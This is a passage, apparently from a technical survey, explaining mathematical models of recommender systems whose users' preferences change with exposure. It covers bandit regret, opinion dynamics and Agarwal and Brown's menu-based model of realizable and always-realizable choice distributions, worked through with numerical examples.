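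Suppose that showing a horror film raises the loss of horror by 1 and lowers that of comedy by 0.5, and that showing a comedy raises the loss of comedy by 1 and lowers that of horror by 0.5. Starting from zero, three horror films in a row have losses of 0, 1 and 2, a total of 3. Horror, comedy, horror has losses of 0, −0.5 and 0.5, a total of zero. Horror, horror, comedy also totals zero. Sato and Ito proved that the total depends only on how often each item appears, not on the order, provided that the matrix of effects A is symmetric (comedy affects horror exactly as horror affects comedy). Over a large number of rounds T, the total loss is roughly T²/2 times Σ_ij p_i A_ij p_j, where p is the item distribution. In the film example, the best distribution is an even split, which has a quarter of the loss of showing only one genre.

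Standard algorithms do badly here even without noise. They observe only the loss of the item they show, so their estimates for the other items go out of date. In Sato and Ito's example, showing item 1 raises both losses by 1, while showing item 2 raises its own loss by 2. When item 1's loss rises, the algorithm switches back to item 2 because of an outdated estimate, and this raises item 2's loss by another 2. The algorithm's regret grows almost as fast as T².

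No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Sato and Ito's proof uses two items that look the same at the start. Showing the harmful one raises the other's loss by ½, while showing the harmless one raises its own loss by only ¼. If the recommender happens to begin with the harmful item, the loss in every later round is ¼ higher than it would have been. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds up to a regret of about 250, which is only 0.2% of the total loss of 125,000. The share is small because losses keep growing in this model, so linear regret is less serious here than in an ordinary bandit. Sato and Ito's algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit in T. It assumes that the loss of an item it hasn't shown may have fallen by up to 1 per round, and picks the item with the lowest possible loss. The model doesn't include forgetting, so a horror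 film shown years ago affects today's loss as much as one shown yesterday.

### Opinions that move toward content

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent both users and items as arrows of length 1 in a space of attributes such as genre or political slant. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If u is the user and v is the item on show, the update is

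u ← u + η(u·v)v, rescaled to length 1,

where u·v is the affinity and η is the step size. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. With η = 0.5 and an initial affinity of 0.5, showing the same item again and again raises the affinity to 0.65, 0.79 and 0.89. Had it started at −0.5, it would have fallen to −0.65, −0.79 and −0.89.

A recommender can do very well here if it finds one item for which the user has positive affinity and shows it forever. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 stays below 1.3 however many rounds there are. Dean and Morgenstern proved that this regret is bounded by a constant for any such item, so low regret is no evidence that the recommender has found what the user originally liked. If a platform with three items gives each of a million users the item closest to their tastes, a million different tastes end up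 as at most three. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse".

They also consider a recommender whose goal is to leave preferences where they started. No single item achieves this unless it matches the user exactly. Mixing items can work: if one item lies 30 degrees to one side of the user and another lies 30 degrees to the other, showing each half the time pulls equally in both directions. With a sufficiently rich catalogue and users who become less impressionable over time, the regret on this new goal grows only as log T. (The same method can move people towards a target the platform chooses, a problem for the later discussion of steering.)

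In other models users stay attached to their first opinion. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, put opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and update them by

new opinion = 0.9 × [w × content + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × initial opinion,

where w is the share of the video that the user watches. People watch more of what they agree with, especially if they or the content are extreme. A user who starts at 0.2 watches 73% of a video with stance 1 and moves to 0.73. After a second such video, the user is at 0.91.

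Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 rounds, with recommenders that explored to different degrees. Less exploration brought more likes and longer viewing. It also made initially moderate populations more extreme, by up to 69% on a measure based on squared opinions. Initially polarised populations became less polarised. At one intermediate level of exploration, a mildly worded video sometimes went viral and drew everyone's opinions towards it.

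The step size in these simulations looks far too large. The first video moves the user by about a quarter of the scale, whereas no group in Liu and colleagues' video experiments shifted by more than 0.05. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with the weight reduced from 0.9 to 0.2 and saw similar patterns, but even then a single video would move this user by about 0.06 of the scale.

### A state the recommender cannot see

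Some content gets clicks today and makes people less willing to click on anything tomorrow. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, represent this willingness by a hidden state h between 0 and 1. Each item has an immediate appeal a and a long-run level b, towards which it pulls the state:

h ← (1 − r)h + r·b.

The rate r is the same for all items, and the probability of a click is a × h. In this example, clickbait has a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a good article has a = 0.6 and b = 1, and r = 0.5. If h starts at 1, showing clickbait repeatedly brings 0.9, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.27 expected clicks in the first four rounds, while showing the good article brings 0.6 every round. Both total 1.8 expected clicks after three rounds, and the good article is ahead from then on.

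An algorithm with low ordinary regret can still settle on clickbait. Ordinary regret holds the history fixed, so both items are multiplied by the same h and clickbait always scores higher, at 0.9h against 0.6h. Khosravi and colleagues compare the recommender with the best sequence of items, and show that standard algorithms can have linear regret on this measure. The best sequence may mix items. If r = 1 and the clickbait is less harmful, with b = 0.6, clickbait alone earns 0.54 per round in the long run, the good article alone earns 0.6, and alternating between them earns 0.63.

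To learn a and b separately, the recommender has to control a state it can't observe. Khosravi and colleagues' main algorithm shows an item with a high b until h is close to 1, then shows the item being tested once, and repeats this cycle. The click rate in those tests estimates a. The algorithm then shows the tested item many times in a row, so that h settles at b and the click rate estimates a × b. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives b, and the algorithm can then plan a schedule. Its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) for moderate values of r. Resets take longer when the state changes slowly. Bringing h within 0.1% of its target takes about 10 showings if r = 0.5, but nearly 700 if r = 0.01. Khosravi and colleagues use other algorithms, with regret of about √T, for states that hardly move during the T rounds and for states that change almost completely after each item.

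This update rule has better empirical support than most. Khosravi and colleagues based its form on work by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang at Google, who showed randomly selected users a different mix of ads and tracked how often they clicked compared with a control group. The difference grew quickly at first and then levelled off exponentially, as h does when one item repeats. The experiments are evidence that people's general willingness to click on ads changed, but not that people came to prefer one kind of ad over another.

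### Users who click less when they notice drift

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, consider people who enjoy the content but don't want it to change them. After a click, the user's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the content. Without a click, the average includes only the first two. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a user who starts at −1 and is always recommended content at +1 moves to −0.2, 0.04 and 0.11 over three clicks, and would approach 0.14 if they kept clicking forever. If they stop after the third click, their opinion moves back to −0.44, then −0.72, then −0.86.

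A user who gradually stops clicking ends up back at their original opinion, but also gives up the platform. As a compromise, the user can cut back on clicking only when their opinion has drifted beyond some tolerance, which keeps the long-run drift within that tolerance. The follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), makes clicks random and adds friends who also influence the user. Each time the user notices too much drift, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed number. If both the recommendations and the friends are far enough from the user's original opinion, that probability goes to zero. If each cut halves it, ten cuts bring it below 0.1%.

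Changing people's opinions now has a cost for a platform that earns money from clicks. Learning also gets harder, because a falling click rate could mean boredom, a poor recommendation or deliberate restraint, and each calls for a different response. It is less clear whether many users behave this way. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people report adapting their behaviour to recommenders, but the users in their model must also know exactly how far their opinions have drifted, and slow change is hard to notice in oneself. Opinions recover in the model because its update rule pulls them back, so we can't infer from it whether real opinions would recover.

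### Finding out what one likes

Perhaps none of these changes in behaviour requires a change in taste. Someone who starts choosing jazz after a recommender introduces them to it may have liked jazz all along without knowing. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to estimate them from experience. After each experience, the update is

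new estimate = old estimate + weight × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment).

The weights depend on which goods the consumer has had together, because the consumer can't easily tell which good in a bundle gave the pleasure. In one of their examples, a consumer has tried four goods once each on their own and once in overlapping pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4). The consumer now tries good 1 alone and enjoys it one unit more than expected. The estimate for good 1 rises by 0.38, but the estimate for good 2 falls by 0.15, because good 1 now gets more of the credit for the pleasure the two gave together. The estimate for good 3 rises by 0.06 and the estimate for good 4 falls by 0.03. An observer who saw only the later choices could easily conclude that good 1 had changed the consumer's taste for the others, as in Sato and Ito's model.

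The consumer eventually learns their true tastes only if they keep getting information about every good from experience. If a provider drops some goods, the consumer's mistakes about them can last forever. Learning is fastest when the consumer tries each good alone and equally often. Among designs that don't require knowing the consumer's tastes, learning is slowest when bundles repeat the most common combinations. A recommender with a popularity bias could therefore keep people from discovering what they like, even if it doesn't change their tastes.

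Clicks alone are poor evidence for deciding between the two readings, because people click on what they expect to enjoy, and those expectations can change under either reading. How much people enjoy an item after clicking is more informative. Suppose someone clicks on jazz more and more often. If they rated it 7 out of 10 the first time and about 7 ever since, they were discovering a taste they already had. If their ratings rose from 4 to 5 to 7, the taste itself probably grew. If their ratings fell with repetition and recovered after a break, that would suggest satiation.

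A second test could be a randomised experiment that gives two groups different recommendations for some months, then gives both groups plenty of experience with all the items. If people were only discovering fixed tastes, the groups should end up making similar choices, whereas strong self-reinforcement could preserve the early differences. Similar choices at the end would not prove discovery, because satiation could have caused differences that later wore off, so the experiment would still need to measure enjoyment along the way. The platform would have to ask a random sample of users about a random sample of items rather than rely on voluntary ratings, because people with strong opinions are more likely to leave reviews, as Leqi and colleagues point out.

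## What can a menu make a person choose?

A recommender that offers a menu influences what a person consumes but does not fully control it. Agarwal and Brown's model lets us calculate exactly which patterns of consumption the recommender can bring about.

### One round of the model

Agarwal and Brown describe T rounds, each with the same four steps:

1. The recommender shows a menu of k different items out of n.
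2. The user picks one of them. The probability of picking item i is f_i / Σ_j f_j, where f_i is the item's current score and the sum runs over the items on the menu.
3. The recommender receives the reward of the chosen item only (bandit feedback).
4. The user's memory vector changes, and the scores may change with it.

The memory vector v lists each item's share of the user's past choices. In the 2022 version of the model, every past choice counts equally. If the user has made t choices and now picks item i, the new memory vector is

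v ← (t·v + e_i)/(t + 1),

where e_i has a 1 for item i and 0 for every other item. (A later version lets old choices fade.) The preference model turns this vector into scores. Each score can depend on the whole vector, so watching horror films may make comedies more or less attractive. The order of past choices has no effect, however: ten horror films followed by ten comedies leave the same memory as alternating between them.

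Suppose a recommender has four videos and shows the user two at a time. The user tires of video 1, so its score is f_1 = 1 − 0.8v_1, where v_1 is the share of past choices that went to video 1. The other three always score 0.4. After 20 choices split evenly, v_1 is 0.25 and video 1 scores 0.8. From a menu of videos 1 and 2, the user picks video 1 with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 66.7%. If they do, v_1 rises to 6/21, the score of video 1 drops to 0.77, and the probability of picking it from the same menu next time drops to 65.9%. After 2,000 evenly split choices, one more would hardly change this probability.

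Agarwal and Brown assume that no score ever falls below some positive number λ, whatever the user has chosen before, a property they call dispersion. In the example λ is 0.2, the score that video 1 would have if the user had never chosen anything else. Because the top of the scale is 1, no item can be more than 1/λ times as attractive as another. Every item on a menu of k therefore has at least a λ/(λ + k − 1) chance of being chosen. With λ = 0.2 and menus of two, that minimum is one in six.

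Economists call the choice rule in step 2 the multinomial logit model. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) lists content selection in recommender systems among its uses. The rule implies that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is on the menu, which is not always realistic. Suppose a menu offers a comedy and a horror film with equal scores, so each gets half the choices. If a near-copy of the horror film is added, the comedy's share falls to a third under the rule, but a viewer in the mood for comedy would probably still choose the comedy.

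### Why this is not an ordinary bandit

When the menu has one item (k = 1), the scores cancel in the choice rule (f_i/f_i = 1) and the model reduces to an ordinary bandit. The recommender can then produce any distribution over items. A menu of all n items would leave the recommender with no influence, because each item's share would be proportional to its score. Menus between these sizes give the recommender partial control.

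In dueling bandits, an older model, the user also compares items. In each round the learner shows a pair and observes only which one the user chooses. Most work on this model assumes that preferences are fixed. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) lets preferences change from round to round, but the causes it gives as examples are external, such as the time of day or the season, rather than the user's past choices.

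The goals differ too. A dueling bandit algorithm looks for the item that users like best, and it may pair an item with itself. Saha and Gupta run two copies of Exp3, each choosing one item of the pair, and both gradually settle on the best item. Agarwal and Brown's recommender must show k different items, and its rewards are separate from the user's preferences, so the video with the highest reward may be one that the user seldom picks.

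### The realizable set

A recommender can also choose its menus at random, for example by showing one menu 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. The user's item distribution is then the average of the two menus' distributions, weighted by 0.3 and 0.7. The realizable set contains every distribution that some mix of menus can produce at the user's current memory vector. It is the convex hull of the menus' choice distributions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

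Four videos can be paired into six menus of two. If their scores are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), video 1 gets 2/3 of the choices in each of the three menus that include it, and the other video gets 1/3. In the remaining three menus, the choices split evenly. However the recommender mixes these menus, video 1 can't get more than 2/3 of the choices overall. To reach 2/3, the recommender has to include video 1 in every menu, and if it pairs video 1 with each of the other three equally often, the overall shares are (2/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9).

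Checking a target by listing menus becomes impractical for larger catalogues. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five items out of 100. The 2022 algorithm solved a linear program with a variable for every menu. In 2023, Agarwal and Brown found a test that needs only one number per item, which they call its menu time:

μ_i = k(x_i/f_i) / Σ_j (x_j/f_j),

where x is the target distribution and the sum runs over all n items. The target is realizable exactly when every μ_i is at most 1.

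Suppose the target is for video 1 to get 70% of choices and the other three videos 10% each. The ratios x_i/f_i are 0.875, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.625. Video 1's menu time would have to be 2 × 0.875/1.625 ≈ 1.08, which is more than 1, so the target is out of reach. If the target for video 1 is 2/3 instead, its menu time is exactly 1.

### Why the test works

Suppose the recommender shows menu S with probability q_S, and let F_S be the sum of the scores on that menu. Item i's share of choices is then

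x_i = Σ q_S f_i/F_S,

summed over the menus that contain item i. Dividing by f_i gives x_i/f_i = Σ q_S/F_S. If we call q_S/F_S the weight of menu S, then x_i/f_i is the total weight of the menus that contain item i. Adding this up over all items counts every menu k times, once for each item on it. The menu time μ_i is therefore the fraction of all the weight that belongs to menus containing item i, and a fraction can't be greater than 1.

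This proves that a target with a menu time above 1 is impossible. Conversely, if no menu time is above 1, the recommender can reach the target. Because the menu times always add up to k, it can distribute weight over menus of k items so that each item has the right fraction. It then shows each menu with probability proportional to the menu's weight times F_S. Menus with a high total score need more showings because each item on them faces stronger competition.

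Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, write the same test as (k − 1)x_i/f_i ≤ Σ_j x_j/f_j, with the sum now over the items other than i. This form makes it easier to see that competitors limit each item's share. An item can have a large share only if enough choices go to other items to fill the remaining k − 1 places on its menus.

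### Building the menus greedily

Agarwal and Brown's construction starts with each item's menu time and uses it up in stages. In each stage, it fills menus with the k items that have the most time left, and items that tie for the last places take turns. The stage ends when another item's remaining time equals theirs, and the process continues until no item has any time left. An item that starts with a menu time of 1 appears on every menu, so its time runs out exactly at the end.

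If the target is an even split and the scores are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the menu times are 2/7 for video 1 and 4/7 for each of the others. Videos 2, 3 and 4 start out tied, so the first stage uses the three pairs among them, with a weight of 1/7 each. This leaves each of the three with 2/7, the same as video 1. The second stage uses the pairs 1 and 2 and 3 and 4, with a weight of 2/7 each. The probability of showing each pair is proportional to its weight multiplied by the sum of its two scores.

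| Menu | Weight | Sum of scores | Probability of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos 1 and 2 | 2/7 | 1.2 | 3/8 |
| Videos 3 and 4 | 3/7 | 0.8 | 3/8 |
| Videos 2 and 3 | 1/7 | 0.8 | 1/8 |
| Videos 2 and 4 | 1/7 | 0.8 | 1/8 |

Video 1 appears in 3/8 of rounds, and the user picks it in two thirds of those, so it is picked in 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 of all rounds, as intended. The user also picks each of the other three videos in a quarter of rounds. Video 1's menu time is only 2/7, so menu time differs from how often an item appears on screen.

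The construction has at most n stages, with at most n menus in each. For 100 items and menus of five, that means at most 10,000 menus instead of 75 million. *Cardinality-Constrained Randomized Assortments with Balanced Market Share* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) uses the same reweighting for products in a shop and gives a simpler method. It lays strips of length μ_i, one for each item i, end to end, for a total length of k. It then picks a random point in the first unit of length and puts on the menu the items at that point and at the points one, two, and so on up to k − 1 units further along. No strip is longer than one unit, so no item can appear twice on a menu. The menu changes only where a strip ends, so n items need at most n different menus. In the example, this method also needs four menus but pairs video 1 with video 3 instead of video 2, which shows that different mixes of menus can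 lead to the same choices.

### What happens when the scores change

Suppose the user has so far chosen only video 1, so its score has fallen to 0.2. Even on every menu, it now gets only 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 of the choices, so the distribution (2/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9) is no longer realizable. Other distributions have become realizable, because video 2 can now get two thirds of the choices if the recommender always pairs it with video 1. Before, it could get at most half.

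An even split is realizable in both states. When video 1 has the lower score, the menu times are 0.8 for video 1 and 0.4 for each of the others, all below 1. The recommender must then show video 1 in three quarters of rounds instead of three eighths. The always-realizable set contains the distributions that are realizable after every history, and it matters for choosing a fair benchmark.

Brown and colleagues show that an even split is always realizable if λ is at least (k − 1)/(n − 1), whatever the preference model. For four items and menus of two, the threshold is 1/3, which is higher than the 0.2 in the example. The threshold has to cover the worst case, in which one item scores λ and all the others score 1. If the other three videos scored 1, video 1 could get at most a sixth of the choices, too few for an even split. In the example, their scores stay at 0.4, so an even split is always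 possible.

A share that is realizable now may also be impossible to sustain. If the recommender starts from an even history and puts video 1 on every menu, video 1 gets 2/3 of choices at first, but its score falls as its share of the memory grows. Its share eventually settles at about 57%, where its score is 0.54 out of a menu total of 0.94 (0.54/0.94 ≈ 0.57). No sequence of menus can keep it above that level. If familiarity instead made video 1 more attractive, with a score of 0.2 + 0.8v_1, its share would start at 50% and climb towards 64%.

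### How much variety do menus force?

When all scores are equal, no item can get more than a 1/k share of the user's choices. The choice from each menu then has an entropy of log k, and mixing menus can't lower it. With menus of five items, the user's choices have an entropy of at least 1.61, even if the recommender makes no effort to diversify.

Unequal scores weaken this effect. An item's share is highest when its score is 1 and every other item on the menu has the lowest possible score, λ, which gives a cap of 1/(1 + (k − 1)λ). With λ = 0.2, the cap is 83% for menus of two, 56% for menus of five and 36% for menus of ten. As λ approaches zero, the cap approaches 100% for every menu size. Menus therefore force variety only to the extent that users are willing to pick items they don't much like, an assumption that doesn't fit a person who only ever watches their own football team.

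A recommender can increase its average reward by showing its best item next to an unattractive one. Suppose the best item has a reward of 1 and a score of 0.8. Next to an item with a reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.4, the average reward per round is 0.83. Next to an item with no reward and a score of 0.1, the average is 0.89, because the user picks the best item more often. If scores and average rewards never change, the recommender can do no better than to show the best single menu every time. This follows from the shape of the realizable set, since an average of several menus can't have a higher average reward than the best of them. Low regret would therefore lead to one repeated menu, just as it led to one repeated item in the ordinary bandit.

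The caps also depend on the simplifying assumptions that the menu always has exactly k items and that the user always picks one. Deng and colleagues let customers leave without buying anything and let the shop show fewer than k products. The shop could then offer a single product, and every purchase would be of that product, though some customers would buy nothing. The caps would also change if an item's attractiveness depended on its slot on the screen, as it does in *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026). If a lower slot halved an item's score, the recommender in the four-video example could raise video 1's cap from 67% to 80% by putting that video at the top and its companion below.

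## What is it fair to compare the recommender with?

Menus of several items give a recommender only partial control, so the best single item is no longer a sensible benchmark. The replacement must be neither too easy nor too hard. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every option is as bad as possible in the next round, then repeats that action forever. Its ordinary regret stays bounded because the alternatives it is compared with do equally badly. If a benchmark is too hard, every algorithm has linear regret, so regret can't distinguish good recommenders from bad ones. In 2022, Agarwal and Brown proved that two natural benchmarks are too hard in this sense, even for a recommender that knows the user's preference model exactly.

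### A split that the user won't keep to

One natural benchmark is the best item distribution that is realizable when the user's history is perfectly even. The counterexample uses menus of two. With a large catalogue and λ close to zero, the scores are approximately

item 1: ½ + ½v_1, item 2: ½ − ½v_1, every other item: ½,

where v_1 is item 1's share of the user's past choices. After an even history, v_1 is close to zero and all items score about ½. The user then splits their choices evenly between items 1 and 2 when those two are on the menu, so the benchmark includes a half-and-half split.

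The split doesn't last. Once item 1 makes up half of the user's memory, it scores 0.75 and item 2 scores 0.25, so the user picks item 1 from the same menu three quarters of the time. If the recommender shows only this menu from the start, item 2's chance of being picked is always half its current share of memory. After 500 rounds, that share has fallen to about 2.5% on average.

Suppose item 1 gives a reward of α per choice in the first half of the rounds, item 2 gives β per choice in the second half, and no other choice gives any reward. With α = 1, β = 22 and T = 1,000, the half-and-half benchmark gets a total reward of 250 + 5,500 = 5,750. A real recommender must trade one reward off against the other, because every choice of item 1 in the first half makes item 2 less attractive in the second. The table shows the highest total reward it can get.

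| Item 1's share of choices in the first half | Reward in the first half | Most it can earn in the second half | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 250 |
| 1/3 | 167 | 5,000 | 5,167 | 583 |
| 1 | 500 | 3,667 | 4,167 | 1,583 |

In the second half, the user picks item 2 with probability at most (1 − v_1)/(2 − v_1), because the other item on the menu scores at least ½. If item 1 had a share p of the first half, v_1 is still at least p/2 in the last round. For all 500 rounds, the table uses the probability from that last round, which is the value most favourable to the recommender.

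Even the best policy, which never lets the user choose item 1, falls 250 short. The shortfall grows in proportion to T, so regret is linear. Knowing all future rewards would not help, because the benchmark assumes a pattern of choices that this user won't sustain. In their general proof, Agarwal and Brown let the adversary set β after the first half. If item 1's share was at most a third, the loss is at least αT/12 (the paper's αT/6 is an arithmetic slip). If it was higher, the loss is at least αT/4 when β is 22α or more.

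### A menu that had to be chosen early

Another natural benchmark is the best fixed mix of menus, taking into account how the user would have changed if the recommender had used that mix from the start. A recommender with perfect foresight could match this benchmark by using that mix. Without foresight, it may have to commit too early.

The counterexample again uses menus of two, and three of its items matter. Items B and C become more attractive as their own shares of memory grow, while item A and all the other items become less attractive as B's share grows. In a long first phase, A and B give the same reward and no other item gives any. The recommender should therefore show A and B in almost every round, since any other item on the menu would take some choices and give no reward. If rewards then stop, a recommender that showed other menus for a substantial part of the first phase has linear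 regret.

But the rewards may instead move to C. In a second phase half as long as the first, C gives a high reward, B gives none, and choosing any other item incurs a penalty. In hindsight, the best fixed menu was B and C. It would have collected only half as much reward in the first phase, but by the second phase the user would have been choosing C about half the time. A user who saw only A and B in the first phase has no history with C. If scores rise from 0.05 for an item with no share of the user's memory to 0.95 for an item with all of it, C scores 0.05 and B scores 0.5, so the user picks C from a menu of the two only 9% of the time. To catch up, C would need roughly as many choices as B received in the first phase, and by then the second phase would be over.

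Arora and colleagues had found the same problem in a more general setting, where one early action could spoil all later rewards. When the environment has a limited memory, they avoided the problem by having the algorithm repeat each action for a long batch of rounds and treat the average result as a single observation. If only the last ten actions matter and each batch lasts 1,000 rounds, earlier batches affect at most 1% of rounds. The policy regret of Exp3 then grows only as T^(2/3). *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) also notes that the adversary must be restricted in some way even when the benchmark is a single repeated action, and that limiting its memory is a well-studied choice.

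Batches don't solve the problem in Agarwal and Brown's 2022 model, because the user never forgets. If the first 500 choices were all of item 1, it takes 500 choices of other items to bring its share down to half, and 4,500 to bring it down to a tenth.

### Distributions that stay within reach

Agarwal and Brown instead compare the recommender with the always-realizable set, which contains the distributions that some mix of menus can produce whatever the history. The half-and-half split in the first counterexample isn't in this set, because no mix of menus can produce it once item 1 has a large share of memory.

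A recommender with access to the preference model could produce an always-realizable distribution in every round, whatever mistakes it had made earlier, by changing the menus as the scores changed. Rewards depend only on which items the user chooses, so the distribution's expected reward in a given round is the same after any history. The benchmark is therefore the same whether it holds the user's history fixed or lets it change. The set of always-realizable distributions is also convex (any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it), which helps algorithms that improve their target in small steps.

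How large is the set? The menu-time test, which requires (k − 1)x_i/f_i to be at most the sum of x_j/f_j over the other items, gives a simple lower bound. In the worst case for item i, it scores λ and every other item scores 1. The sum is then 1 − x_i, and the condition becomes

x_i ≤ λ/(λ + k − 1).

A distribution is realizable under any preference model if no item's share exceeds this cap. For menus of five with λ = 0.2, the cap is 4.8%, so an even split over any 21 items qualifies.

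For an even split over all n items, the cap gives the threshold from the previous section, λ ≥ (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is about 0.04 for 100 items and menus of five. Below that threshold, the set may be empty, since in any distribution at least one item has a share of 1/n or more. One example is a user who tires of each item in proportion to its share of memory, with scores f_i = 1 − (1 − λ)v_i. After a history of nothing but item i, that item scores λ and all the others score 1, which is the worst case. No distribution is always realizable for this user if λ is below the threshold.

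Agarwal and Brown's papers assume somewhat more than this.

| Condition | n = 100, k = 5 | n = 10,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| λ ≥ (k − 1)/(n − 1), from the menu-time test | 0.040 | 0.0019 |
| λ ≥ k/n, in the 2023 paper | 0.050 | 0.0020 |
| λ ≥ k²/n, in the 2022 paper | 0.250 | 0.0400 |

The k²/n condition is restrictive. With 100 items, it rules out menus of more than ten, because λ can't exceed 1. It comes from a cruder proof, based on the fact that if an item is on every menu, the user picks it with probability at least λ/k. The proof requires this to be at least k/n, an upper limit on how often a randomly included item appears on a menu. The condition also ensures that points near the even split are always realizable, which the 2022 paper requires because its learning method has to steer the user's memory to various such points. For 100 items and menus of five, each share must be able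 to differ from 1% by up to 0.04 percentage points. By the menu-time test, λ ≥ 0.042 is enough for this too.

### Does variety guarantee feasibility?

The abstract of the 2022 paper closely links variety to feasibility: "all sufficiently high-entropy distributions are instantaneously realizable at any history". If this held for ordinary diversity constraints, a platform that wanted varied consumption could ignore feasibility, because it could achieve every distribution it was willing to accept.

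The theorem behind the claim is weaker. Suppose the constraint requires entropy of at least log n − g. Choose a tolerance τ of at least exp(−g), and suppose that

λ ≥ k² exp(g/τ)/n.

Then every distribution that meets the constraint is within a total variation distance of some constant times τ from an always-realizable distribution. The proof breaks a high-entropy distribution into pieces, leaving out a small remainder. Each piece is close to an even split over at least n/exp(g/τ) items. Under the condition on λ, even splits over that many items are always realizable, and so are mixtures of them, because the set of always-realizable distributions is convex.

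With g = 2, the constraint requires about as much variety as an even split over 13.5% of the catalogue. The smallest tolerance the theorem allows is then τ ≈ 0.135, which makes exp(g/τ) about 2.6 million. Since λ can't be greater than 1, the catalogue needs more than 2.6 million × k² items. For menus of five, that is about 66 million items even if the user always likes everything equally, and about 330 million if λ = 0.2. A larger tolerance greatly reduces these numbers, to about 1,400 items with τ = 0.5 and λ = 1, but the two distributions can then differ by some constant times half of all choices, so the theorem guarantees very little.

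The cap also determines how much entropy guarantees exact feasibility. With menus of five and λ = 0.2, no item may have more than 4.8% of choices in the worst case. The highest-entropy distribution that reaches this cap gives one item 4.8% and splits the rest evenly among the others. For 100 items, its entropy is 0.037 below the maximum, so a constraint that lets entropy fall g below the maximum guarantees feasibility only if g is below 0.037. This limit rises to about 0.25 for 10,000 items and 0.47 for a million.

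Looser constraints allow distributions far outside the always-realizable set. With 100 items and g = 2, a user could choose one item 58% of the time, which is twelve times the cap, and still meet the constraint by splitting the remaining choices evenly among the other items.

Feasibility doesn't guarantee variety either. A user with fixed tastes might always give one item a score of 1 and every other item 0.2. If the recommender shows the favourite with the same four companions every time, the favourite gets 56% of choices and each companion gets 11%. This distribution is always realizable because the user's scores never change. Its entropy is 1.30, but the constraint with g = 2 and 100 items requires 2.61.

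So the two sets overlap around the even split, but neither contains the other in general. Agarwal and Brown therefore measure regret against distributions in both sets, which are varied enough to meet the constraint and can always be realized. They also see their results as "an intrinsic argument" for diversity constraints, since the patterns that lead users down rabbit holes are the ones no algorithm can reliably compete with. Their counterexamples support caution about patterns that are hard to reverse. But the argument concerns what a recommender can guarantee when rewards may change in any way, and a platform with fairly stable rewards could earn more by giving up that guarantee.

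### What the benchmark leaves out

The always-realizable set can be so small that it excludes most of what a platform wants. Agarwal and Brown acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the benchmark is "fairly restrictive" and that the best item may get only about one choice in n, where n is the number of items. In their example, an item scores k/n after every history, where k is the menu size. With 100 items and menus of five, the item scores 0.05, and if everything else scores 1, the user picks it at most 1.2% of the time. No recommender could do better with an item that the user never likes much, so this case is not really a flaw in the benchmark.

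The objection is more serious for items that users like after some histories but not after others, because the benchmark limits each item to the share it could have after its worst history. In the earlier example, the user tires of items in proportion to their share of memory, with 100 items, menus of five and λ = 0.2. If five items give a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, a recommender that always shows those five gets a reward of 1 in every round, since the user has nothing else to choose. But no always-realizable distribution can give any item more than 4.8%, so the best one gets only 0.24 per round. A recommender could therefore have no regret against this benchmark while getting less than a quarter of the reward it would get by repeating one menu.

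Variety alone doesn't explain this gap. The recommender could show the five items that give reward in 71% of rounds and random menus of the other 95 in the rest. In the long run, this pattern would average a reward of 0.71 per round and have an entropy of about 3.06. Every always-realizable distribution for this user has an entropy of at least 3.04, so a constraint at that level would allow this pattern as well as those distributions. The benchmark excludes the higher-reward pattern because the recommender couldn't reproduce its exact shares after some histories, such as one in which the user has only ever chosen one of the five, even though a recommender following the pattern would never produce such a history.

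### Why a larger benchmark is hard to use

The benchmark could instead include every self-sustaining distribution, meaning one that is realizable when the user's memory already matches it. In the earlier four-video example, a recommender that always shows video 1 can keep that video at about 57% of choices, even though the user tires of it. This benchmark would include that distribution, whereas the always-realizable set limits video 1 to a third of choices.

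However, Agarwal and Brown proved that finding the best self-sustaining distribution is NP-hard in general, even when the recommender knows the preference model and the rewards never change. This means that an efficient method for finding it would also solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known. To prove the result, they constructed a user whose preferences encode maximum independent set, the known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no direct link between any two of them.

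A small version has five items and menus of three. Only item 1 gives a reward. The other four items are films A, B, C and D, which always score 0.2. In the network, A is linked to B, B to C, and C to D. Item 1's score depends on which films each make up at least a fifth of the user's memory. If no two of those films are linked, item 1 scores 0.2 plus another 0.2 for each of them. If any two are linked, it scores only 0.2.

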